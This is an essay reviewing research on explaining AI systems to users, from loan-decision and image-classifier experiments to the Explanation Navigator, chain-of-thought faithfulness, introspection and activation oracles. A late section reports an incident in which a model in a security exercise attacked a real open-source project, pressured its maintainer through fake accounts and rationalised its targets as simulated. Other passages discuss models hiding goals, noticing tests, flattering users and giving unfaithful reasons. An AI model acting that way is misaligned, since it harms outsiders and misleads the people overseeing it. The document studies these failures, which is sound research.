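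Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI produce the same illusion. Forty people took part under supervision and 107 online, all playing private lenders on a website where people apply for loans. Participants saw 16 applications, each with the AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how much each of seven features had raised or lowered that estimate compared with the average. The researchers then examined how well participants understood the AI's workings in general. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), participants consistently rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it.

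Even accurate shading can suggest a false general rule. An AI might treat self-employment as a risk only when someone applies for a loan alone. A user who has seen only solo applications may think the AI treats self-employment as a risk for every applicant, until she has to predict the result for a couple. The program in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) is meant to correct such conclusions.

Chromik and colleagues measured the illusion by comparing ratings before and after an examination. In the loan experiment, the researchers asked for ratings only at the end and inferred the illusion from how people behaved. They had some evidence for it, because participants who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding of the important features kept fewer of their correct judgements (a correlation of −0.29) and were no more accurate (0.05). But people who tend to trust automation also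 gave higher ratings (0.34) and kept fewer correct judgements (−0.19), so trust could account for some of the pattern.

Tiredness could also have played a part. The GPT-4 group took 62 minutes on average to finish a study that the researchers had expected to take 30, for £4 plus 5 pence per correct decision. By the end, some may have accepted the AI's advice just to finish sooner. The researchers could have tested whether the illusion was responsible by asking people to rate their understanding, predict the AI's advice on new applications, and then rate their understanding again. If ratings fell more in the GPT-4 group than in the dashboard group, that would be good evidence that free conversation strengthens the illusion.

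### Experiments in which asking questions helped

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht et al., 2024) reports a more encouraging result. Participants had to learn how a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They first guessed its predictions for a set of people without help. In the learning phase, they guessed again, saw the model's prediction and an explanation, and tried a slightly altered case. Finally, they guessed its predictions for the original set, again without help.

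One group read all the explanations in a report. The other got the same explanations one at a time by clicking on questions, such as which features mattered most and what would happen if one of them changed. The groups did about equally well at the start, but the group that clicked on questions did significantly better at the end (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of this group would outscore a randomly chosen reader about 65% of the time. Yet the question group didn't rate their understanding any higher than the readers did. This differs from Chromik's study, where participants overestimated how much they had learned.

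Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 people who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions about the effect of changing a single feature, usually after finding out which features mattered. But both groups rated these questions the least useful. The questions may have helped, or more motivated people may have asked more of them.

There are two reservations about this result. First, the researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107, after removing those who seemed inattentive. They had added a meaningless feature called "work-life balance" and excluded anyone who used it to justify a final prediction. Some of these people may have been paying attention but misunderstood the model, and understanding was what the experiment was supposed to measure. Almost equal numbers remained in each group, which is mildly reassuring. Second, the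 researchers had made the task easier after a trial with 80 computer science students, who struggled with medical terms and couldn't remember numerical thresholds. Most real lending models would be harder to learn.

Zhang, Yang and Li (*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, 2023) tested conversation in which people could ask anything. Their 120 participants were students and staff at a university in Singapore. They saw five images that three classifiers had all labelled identically, with an explanation for each classifier, and had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The explanations were heat maps for half of them and regions outlined by LIME for the other half. Half of all participants then spent about 15 minutes discussing an example with a human expert they believed was a chatbot. The others spent 15 minutes rereading the example, and everyone then took the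 same test again.

Conversation raised the share of correct choices from 82% to 92% for heat maps and from 38% to 53% for LIME. The readers' scores hardly changed, going from 81% to 79% for heat maps and from 37% to 40% for LIME. Guessing would give 33%. The people who discussed LIME still got almost half of the choices wrong, but their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.0 to 5.3 out of 7.

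The conversations revealed misunderstandings that the experts hadn't foreseen. Several people thought the heat map showed actual heat and that the classifier recognised animals by their temperature. One asked how it could measure heat from a picture. Others thought the explanation method was the program that classified the images. Someone with either misunderstanding can't learn much by looking at the heat map longer, but an expert can correct it in one reply.

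However, Zhang and colleagues had chosen images for which the better classifier also had the more sensible explanation. Participants could do well by learning that a good classifier relies on the animal's head and body, not the background. The analyst with the aerial photographs would have passed that kind of test, yet her program highlighted the vehicles and was still wrong every evening. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether people's increased trust was justified.

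Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the hidden expert with software. They used a model that can read both images and text to write thousands of practice conversations about explanations. A second program removed answers it classified as false, and they trained the model on the rest. They repeated this five times. In a test, 20 people talked to the trained chatbot, 20 talked to the original model and 20 reread the material. The share of correct choices rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the trained chatbot, 8 with the original model and 2 with rereading. The test had only five images, so 21 points is about one more correct choice per person.

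The researchers tested four explanation methods, so only five people used each combination of method and chatbot. Annotators also judged about one in six of the trained chatbot's answers factually wrong. Trust in the explanations still rose more among the people who used this chatbot than in the other groups.

### Why the results differ

The experiments compared dialogue with different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether it helps. The table leaves out Chromik and colleagues, who didn't test a dialogue.

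| | Participants | Dialogue | Alternative | Test | Did dialogue do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* | 306 online workers | Scripted or GPT-4 chat | Dashboard | Knowing when to follow advice | No, and worse with GPT-4 |
| Mindlin and colleagues | 107 online workers | Clickable questions | Full report | Predicting the model | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | 120 students and staff | Hidden human expert | Rereading | Choosing the best model | Yes |
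| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 60 university participants | Trained chatbot | Rereading | Choosing the best model | Yes |
| Kruschel and colleagues | 42 people with decision-making jobs | Language-model chat | Written answers | Predicting rentals, understanding the model, finding its errors | No |

Dialogue did better when the alternative gave people no way to get their own questions answered. In Singapore, people who reread the material learned nothing new about what had puzzled them, and Mindlin's readers had to find what they needed in a long report. The advantage disappeared when the alternative was better. The dashboard in the loan experiment let people pick one explanation at a time, much as Mindlin's clickable questions did, and Kruschel and colleagues based their fixed answers partly on common questions from earlier tests. So people may benefit mainly from getting the right answer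 at the right moment, whether or not it comes through conversation. Zhang and colleagues could test this by turning the 397 questions they collected in 2023 into a written guide and comparing it with the human expert.

The experiments also tested different abilities. Someone who can predict an AI's output doesn't necessarily know whether it is correct, and Mindlin and colleagues didn't separate the model's correct predictions from its mistakes.

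To overrule the AI, people also need some evidence of where it fails. In Kruschel's study, the researchers told participants that the model was inaccurate, gave them 16 practice cases, half of which it got badly wrong, and showed them the true number of rentals each time. In the test that followed, participants' predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model. People in the loan experiment had only a tutorial and one practice example. The loan researchers cite a study in which a tutorial on an AI's limitations reduced overreliance. Practice on cases that reveal the AI's errors may therefore improve a loan officer's judgement more than a better chatbot would.

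The bicycle study is too small to show that chat and written answers are equally good. People who chatted were off by 101 bicycles, and those with written answers were off by 98. With 42 people, the true effect of chat could plausibly range from reducing the error by about 10 bicycles to increasing it by about 15. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change the result, but a reduction of 10 would matter because it is about half the amount by which people improved on the model. They plan a larger study that includes people with no assistance, a model that users can't inspect and a more realistic share of errors.

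Differences between participants could also matter. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports mixed findings on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. It also cites a study in which people new to AI gained less from explanations than experts did, but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason. Most participants in the loan experiment had no background in machine learning, which may have made them easier to persuade.

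Few of the people in these experiments were operational users. Online workers played loan officers, and Kruschel's participants made decisions in their jobs but didn't run a bicycle-hire service. A real loan officer may know little about AI but a lot about lending. She might notice a problem that an online worker would miss, such as an explanation that gives too much weight to a gap in someone's employment. She also has more reason than an online worker, who stands to lose 5 pence, to care about a wrong refusal.

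On the other hand, the loan officer learns much less from experience than the people who practised with bicycle rentals. If she approves a loan, she may not know for years whether that was a mistake. If she follows the AI and refuses a good applicant, she will probably never find out, because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid. She could therefore use the system for years and become more confident in its refusals without ever seeing evidence that they were right.

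## Explanation Navigator: correcting what users wrongly infer from an answer

A loan officer can read every number in an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion the numbers don't support. The refused loan applicant did this when she saw "+20 and −10" and blamed her missed payment. An explanation's explanatory scope is the set of conclusions it can support. In *Explanation Navigator*, published in September 2026, Yueqing Xuan, Kacper Sokol and Danula Hettiachchi studied what people do when they want to know something outside that scope. They then built a chatbot to correct the resulting mistakes.

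### Nine people and one refusal

The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each considered the case of "Alex", who wants a higher credit limit. A neural network scores applicants from 0 to 100 using six features, such as their on-time payment rate and the share of available credit they have used. The lender approves anyone who scores at least 50, and Alex scores 31.

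Participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time. A feature-importance chart showed how much each feature had raised or lowered it compared with an average applicant. A counterfactual gave the smallest changes that would get Alex approved. The third explanation was a set of what-if curves, each showing the score Alex would get if one feature took other values and the rest stayed the same. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these as individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots.

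The researchers asked four questions about each explanation and told participants to use only the one in front of them. No explanation could answer all four:

| | Importance chart | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on Alex's score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did a given feature raise or lower his score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value of that feature raise or lower it? | No | No | Yes |
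| What could he change to score 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

People generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely noticed, and they worked out an answer anyway. Seven of the nine participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine ranked the features by looking at the curves.

One participant decided that paying on time had mattered most to Alex's score because its curve was the steepest. Some invented numbers show why this doesn't follow. Suppose the average applicant scores 43, pays on time 90% of the time and uses 35% of the available credit. Alex also pays on time 90% of the time, but he uses 95% of his credit. His other features are average. Each extra percentage point of on-time payments adds 0.5 to the score, and each extra percentage point of credit used subtracts 0.2. Compared with the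 average applicant, the two features contribute:

on-time payments: (90 − 90) × 0.5 = 0

credit used: (95 − 35) × (−0.2) = −12

The payment curve is more than twice as steep, but credit use accounts for the entire difference between 43 and 31. The curves don't show this because they contain no information about the average applicant.

The word "impact" is ambiguous. Someone who takes it to mean "which feature would change the score most if Alex changed it?" has good reason to look for a steep curve, so some of the participants' mistakes may be disagreements about what the question meant. Still, a user who doesn't know the word has two meanings can easily act on the wrong one.

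Four participants made a different mistake with the importance chart, assuming that a feature's contribution showed how the score would respond if that feature changed. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, Alex needed to increase them. But credit use contributes −12 in the example above, and using more credit would lower his score further. With a neural network, even someone who knows the average can't safely infer the direction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at showing whether raising a feature will raise the output. Running the model with the changed value is more reliable.

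Participants also assumed that Alex's curves applied to other people. In a model of Boston house prices that Goldstein and colleagues examined, older homes tended to have higher predicted prices in areas where homes had many rooms, and lower ones elsewhere. One area's curve would therefore mislead someone asking about another.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi call such explanations "leaky", after a term programmers use for software that hides details its users turn out to need. Here, the hidden detail is that the curves involve no comparison with other applicants. This matters to someone who asks what mattered most, but not to someone who asks what would happen if Alex paid on time more often, so whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question. People who don't know the hidden detail make their own assumption instead.

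The researchers may have overlooked one of these assumptions. All nine participants thought they could add up the effects of changing several features, and the researchers counted this as a supported use of the curves. But each curve keeps the other features fixed. In an artificial example by Goldstein and colleagues, raising one feature lowers the output when another feature is negative and raises it when that feature is positive. If both features change, adding up the effects from their two curves could give the wrong answer. The later online study avoided this problem by asking for a single change.

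### Why more explanations didn't repair the mistake

An obvious remedy is to show people the explanation they are missing. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, had proposed pairing explanations that make up for each other's gaps. For example, a chart may show that cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, and the patient may conclude that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual could show that lower blood pressure and more exercise would change the prediction. By itself, the counterfactual might suggest that those two matter most, which the chart corrects. The paper measures what a second explanation adds as:

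new information = information in the second explanation − information it shares with the first

It recommends some overlap, so that people can connect the two. The proposal came without a user study, and the interviews suggest that it overlooks how people's beliefs about the first explanation affect what they learn from a second. Participants saw all three explanations of Alex's score on one dashboard, which together answered all four questions, but they often settled on one explanation and used it for everything. One had ranked the features from the curves, saw that the importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that curves were a good way to rank features. Another couldn't make sense of the chart and kept using the curves.

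Participants then questioned a conversational explainer that, like SimXAI, used a language model to pick a suitable explanation for each question. The explainer didn't tell them why the explanation they had started with couldn't answer their question. After reading about feature importance, one participant still believed that the counterfactual identified the important features. Another insisted on using the curves to rank features because the curves also showed the effect of changes.

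These participants reconsidered their answers only because an interviewer asked them to. A user who believes she has her answer normally has no reason to ask again. Under Arioua and Croitoru's rules, an explanation succeeds once no puzzling statement remains, so her false conclusion would never count as something left to explain.

The interviews are good evidence that this happens, but they don't show how often. Only nine people took part, all of them used the dashboard before the chatbot, and the paper doesn't report how many corrected their mistakes at each stage.

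### How the Navigator corrects a user

Teachers face a similar problem with students who hold false beliefs about science. One method is a refutation text, which states a common mistake, says it is wrong and gives the correct account. In *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024) combined 76 studies and found that such texts consistently corrected misconceptions better than texts without a refutation.

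The Navigator applies this method to explanations of AI. Suppose a user is looking at Alex's curves and types "Which factor mattered most?"

1. A language model, GPT-5.1, identifies what she wants to know, which is how the features rank for Alex's current score.
2. It compares this with a stored description of the curves. For each type of explanation, the researchers had written down its purpose, how the software generates it and what it can't show, including mistakes they had seen in the interviews.
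3. It tells her that the curves can't rank the features, and why. Each curve changes one feature and keeps the others fixed, so it shows how the score would respond, but not how much the feature contributed to the score Alex has now.
4. It calls a function that calculates feature importance, displays the chart and explains why this one answers her question.

If the curves can answer the question, the Navigator uses them and skips the last two steps. The curves stay on the screen throughout, so she can compare the two explanations. MYCIN could correct a doctor who was mistaken about its conclusions, while the Navigator corrects a mistake about what an explanation means.

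It mentions only the limit that matters for the question. A complete list would be very long, and users would have to work out which items affected them.

### The 316-person study

The researchers tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Half saw importance charts and half saw curves. Within each half, one group saw only the explanation and a short note about its purpose. A second group could also question a restricted chatbot that explained the relevant limitation but didn't supply another explanation. The third group used the full Navigator. Each of the six groups had 51 to 54 people.

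Participants first studied explanations for two sample applicants. Those with a chatbot asked it about 12 questions on average. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. The explanation contained the answer to four of these. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| | Importance chart | Curves |
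|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the limit | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

All differences within each column were statistically significant. The Navigator improved recognition by 37 percentage points for the charts and 44 for the curves, but people who used it still missed more than a third of the limits.

The Navigator also helped people read what the explanations did show. Correct answers to questions about this rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for the charts and by 13.4 percentage points for the curves. On these questions, the full Navigator was not significantly better than the restricted chatbot, which is unsurprising because both gave the same kind of answer when the explanation was adequate.

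People with a chatbot may simply have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Both chatbot groups had instructions to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, with suggested questions much like those in the test. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people without a chatbot. But they did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, and they would have done worse on these if they had become indiscriminately cautious. The Navigator's advantage over the restricted version is more convincing, because those two groups had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi suggest that seeing a suitable explanation next to an unsuitable one makes the difference between them clearer.

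The study had no group whose chatbot supplied the right explanation without mentioning the limits of the original one, which is roughly what existing conversational explainers do. The online results therefore show that adding the right explanation is better than only stating the limits, but they don't show whether stating the limits adds anything once users have that explanation. The evidence that it does comes from the nine interviews.

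People also took the test right after using the chatbot, and the correction may not last. Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, gave 64 trainee teachers refutation texts about educational myths. Their belief in the myths fell at first, but after 30 days it was back to about its original level, though still slightly lower than for myths the texts hadn't covered. Ferrero and colleagues also cite a study in which corrections of mistakes about physics lasted two months.

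### Limits that someone has to list first

The Navigator worked under favourable conditions. The model had six features, and the researchers tested two well-known types of explanation whose limits they could describe in advance. They had also watched people misread both. Developers of a new type of explanation would have to observe users first, because research cited by Zhang and colleagues has found that experts are poor at estimating what laypeople know. The language model may still detect a mistake that isn't in the stored description, but the study didn't test this.

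The Navigator also has to interpret the question correctly. The researchers checked 100 of the 1,251 questions people had asked and found that it had chosen a suitable function for 83. They didn't report how often it correctly judged whether a question was within an explanation's scope. A mistake in that judgment could be worse than a poor choice of chart, because the Navigator might tell a user that her correct conclusion was wrong.

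It is unclear how much the Navigator would help an experienced loan officer. She might notice when a conclusion makes no sense for a borrower, but her knowledge of lending could also make a false assumption seem more plausible. Earlier research found that even data scientists misuse explanation tools. The study tested whether people understood the explanations, not whether they made better loan decisions.

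### What satisfaction fails to detect

The Navigator didn't significantly change how easy people found the explanations to understand. For the curves, one group recognised 16% of the limits and another 61%, yet their ratings didn't differ significantly.

Explaining a limit can make people less satisfied. Among people who saw importance charts, those who used the restricted chatbot recognised far more of the limits than those without a chatbot, but rated the charts as less detailed. A developer who relied on this rating would have removed the correction. The full Navigator avoided this problem, and people found it more useful than the restricted version, probably because it also answered their questions.

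Confidence can be misleading too. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 200 people judged eight statements about models that predict disease. The correct answer for four of the statements was "cannot infer from the explanation", but people chose it fewer than two times on average. For two of the four types of explanation, people who missed that the explanation couldn't settle a statement were significantly more confident than those who recognised it. People were also most likely to misinterpret the explanations they found easiest to understand.

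A conversation that ends when the user is satisfied may end just after she has drawn a false conclusion. The Navigator has the same weakness because it responds only to questions. The study required people to ask several questions, but a user who has already ranked the features by the steepness of their curves may see no need to ask which one matters most.

Developers could have the program ask her instead, "Which factor do you think mattered most, and how can you tell?" If she mentions the steepest curve, the Navigator could correct her just as if she had asked the question herself. This would take more of her time, so it makes most sense where a wrong conclusion could do serious harm.

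## Language models that answer questions about their own behaviour

The Explanation Navigator, like TalkToModel, uses a language model to explain a separate predictive model. People also ask language models to explain their own behaviour. A nurse who uses one to summarise a patient's notes can ask in her own words why it left out a test result, then ask as many follow-up questions as she likes. She needs no special software, and developers don't have to anticipate her questions.

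MYCIN built its explanations from a record of the rules it had tried. A language model instead writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by continuing the conversation so far. *What Would Falsify It?*, a paper from September 2026, points out that the explanation is a separate computation, which starts from the answer the model has already given. That computation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may only produce an account that fits it.

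*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes David, who is planning a weekend trip with a travel assistant based on a language model. He has told it that he is bringing a child, likes the outdoors and is on a budget. When he asks why it recommended a destination, the assistant replies that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because of the child and his love of the outdoors. David is happy with this and asks nothing more. But the assistant could have given the same answer if it had picked the destination mainly because travel articles mention it often, and David could not tell from the reply whether it had.

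*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models sometimes give users what they seem to want to hear, and can produce coherent reasons for a wrong answer. Asking a model to justify its answer can also change the answer.

### A model that teaches people about itself

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it would be a waste not to use models' ability to hold a conversation. They contrast two ways of understanding a model. In "inspective" interpretability, researchers open up the model and examine its parts. In agentic interpretability, the model works out over several turns what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses this to improve her mental model of how it behaves. It can offer a clarification or suggest something to explore before she asks.

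They argue that without a model of the user, an explainer has to guess what she needs or explain everything at length. In Mathur and Desai's example, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times because it hasn't detected that she keeps misreading which term to isolate. Moore and Paris had doubted that developers could write a detailed description of every user, but a language model can infer much of this information from what the user has already typed.

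Kim and colleagues also value understanding for its own sake, whereas most interpretability research treats an explanation as a means to something else, such as fixing a fault. They worry that people will fall further behind as models improve, and want models to help people keep up.

Kim and colleagues' main example of teaching is chess. Earlier research had taught grandmasters some of the concepts used by AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It identifies that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and picks a concept just beyond what she could manage alone. It names the concept, for example "super_chess_37", sets her puzzles about it and answers her questions. To test her, researchers would show her new positions and ask whether the concept applies. If nobody could check her answers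 directly, they would see whether her chess rating improved.

This is closer to Walton's examination than to a conversation that stops when the user is satisfied. But the example is hypothetical. Chess is also a favourable case, because a player who has learned something false will lose games, while the nurse who hears why a model left out a test result gets no such feedback.

Kim and colleagues concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model and may miss important behaviour, particularly if the model is deceptive. For high-stakes safety work, such as looking for hidden goals, they think inspecting the model's internals may be better. They considered most models in 2025 cooperative enough to make the approach worthwhile, but thought this might not last.

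"Open-model surgery" is a proposed partial answer to the problem of deception. Researchers would question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see happening inside it.

Models often have little insight into why they behave as they do, which is a more basic problem than deception. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and compare models to native speakers who can't explain their own grammar. For example, a model may handle long documents badly but not mention it when someone asks how to get better results. They suggest that the user and the model investigate its behaviour together, with the user proposing test cases and both looking at what the model does. This is sensible, but the evidence then comes from the test cases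 rather than the model's account of itself.

Testing the approach is also hard, because each user's replies change the explanation they get. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users during development. These would be cheap, but they might not make the mistakes people make, such as the belief, seen in the Singapore experiment, that a heat map showed an animal's temperature.

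### Whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own answer by adding something to the prompt that might change the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again in a new conversation, with a note that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model answers C. If this happens reliably, the note changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so researchers can look for the note there too.

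*Lie to Me* (2026) summarises several such studies. One found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length, though it tested only one kind of hint. In another, Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2%. Someone who had only seen it acknowledge harmful hints would naturally conclude that it reported every hint.

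Unfaithful reasoning also appears when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between answers. For example, a researcher might ask a model whether river A is longer than river B and, in a separate conversation, whether B is longer than A. If the model answers "yes" both times and argues well for each answer, at least one of the arguments must be unsound. Reasoning models did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

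*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations help other language models predict what it will do. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger models gave more helpful explanations in one family of open models, but there was no clear trend with size among commercial ones.

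So these explanations contain information about the model, and David would be wrong to ignore his assistant's reply completely. But two thirds of the mistakes remained even in the best case, and the study doesn't show whether people would improve as much as the software did. An explanation can also help predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model produced its answer. "I tend to recommend parks to families" may be true of the assistant even if it has no bearing on how it chose this park.

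These results are hard to combine into one figure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so each test uses a different substitute for faithfulness, and the substitutes can give conflicting results. *What Would Falsify It?* notes that even a clear omission has two possible causes. The computation that produced the explanation may never have used the hint, or it may have used the hint but left it out of the text. Reading more transcripts won't show which of the two happened.

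### Introspection, and training for it

Researchers can test whether a model can report on its own workings by altering them and asking the model about the change. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading a text and writing a reply. Researchers can add numbers that represent a concept to these activations while the model runs. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports Lindsey's (2025) finding that models can sometimes detect the addition and describe the concept.

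This kind of test is good because the researchers know the right answer and the model can't simply read it in the conversation. But a model that is only sometimes right is of limited use to someone who has one reply and can't tell whether it is right. Noticing an artificial disturbance may also be easier than knowing why one destination seemed better than another.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to train language models to explain their own workings better. They ran interpretability experiments to find out what different parts of a model represented, how its activations affected one another and which words in the input influenced its output. They then trained models on tens of thousands of these findings, written as explanations. The models could also explain some new cases. A model trained on its own workings generally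 explained them better than a different model did, even when the other model was much more capable.

That suggests a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks, so Kim and colleagues' comparison with native speakers may understate what training can achieve. But the trained explanations can only be as reliable as the experiments that supplied the right answers. The result is also weak evidence about models without such training.

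### Right answers and a wrong action

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model attacked people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attacks caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the simulation.

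The institute's researchers then investigated whether better information would have stopped it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They either let the model continue its task from each edited summary, with software simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

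With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, perhaps partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a safety test. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models.

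The models' answers about harm were correct but didn't reliably predict what the models would do. A supervisor who had stopped Mythos 5 to ask whether attacking the project would be harmful might have heard "yes" and felt reassured. Her question would have tested whether the model could recognise the harm, but not whether recognising it affected the model's actions during a long task.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped her either. In runs where models attacked, they considered harm to real people in 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking he was simulated. For example, it inferred that he was an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers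 found pointed towards a simulation, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning.

Across 100 other simulated exercises, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. It may have suspected this all along without writing it down, or the question may have prompted a new guess.

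The researchers acknowledge that they studied only cybersecurity tasks and that models sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. They also relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify. The mismatch between answers and actions is better supported than their explanation for it, because they could observe the actions directly.

### Asking a second model

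Another approach is to ask a second model that has access to the first one's activations. Karvonen and colleagues call the second model an activation oracle. They train a copy of the model they want to study, the target, to answer questions about the target's activations.

Suppose they want to know whether the target regards a film review as positive. They run the target on the review and record some of its activations. They then give the oracle the question "Is this a positive sentiment?", preceded by a placeholder for each recorded activation. As the oracle processes a placeholder, the researchers add the recorded activation to the oracle's own:

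new activation = own activation + recorded activation × (length of own / length of recorded)

The last factor gives the recorded activation the same length as the oracle's own. If the oracle's activation has length 10 and the recorded one has length 50, this shrinks the recorded one to a fifth of its size.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the target has received, and some are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words that came just before or after the activations.

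The researchers also run harder tests on models with planted secrets. One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another test, the target followed hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

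The team also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, then gave the oracle the activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. The oracle got about 14% of the facts right with three open models and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. Yet the open models themselves answered more than 80% correctly when the researchers asked them directly. An oracle is therefore most useful for finding information that a model won't give when asked.

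Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle often guessed wrong and didn't indicate when it was unsure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles also invent details or give answers too vague to disprove. They may also reconstruct the text the target was reading and answer from that. Such an answer may be right, but it reveals nothing about the target's reasoning beyond what a person could learn by reading the text.

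Bauer and colleagues improved the oracle's training, partly by asking about what the target would write next, which is harder to guess from the earlier text. The oracle's overall score rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is the score for guessing, but it still often invented details.

A simple precaution is to ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, wrong answers would fall from 534 to about 11, but right answers would also fall from 466 to about 183.

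Checks like these need facts that the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without them. One copy of the target describes an activation in words, and another copy has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers score the result as:

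score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions carried a lot of information about the activations.

Some statements in a description may still be false. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about someone grabbing a carrot, the description suggested that it was already planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted the change into activations and added them to the model. About half the time, this steered the model away from "rabbit", most often to "mouse" or "house", so the description had identified something that affected the output. But it also included a quotation about a white jacket that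 appeared nowhere in the text.

A false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to spot than an invented quotation, which anyone can catch by checking the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods. The company found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly check whether Claude had these suspicions, but signs of them became less frequent when researchers made test scenarios more realistic, as one would expect if the method worked.

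In another test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

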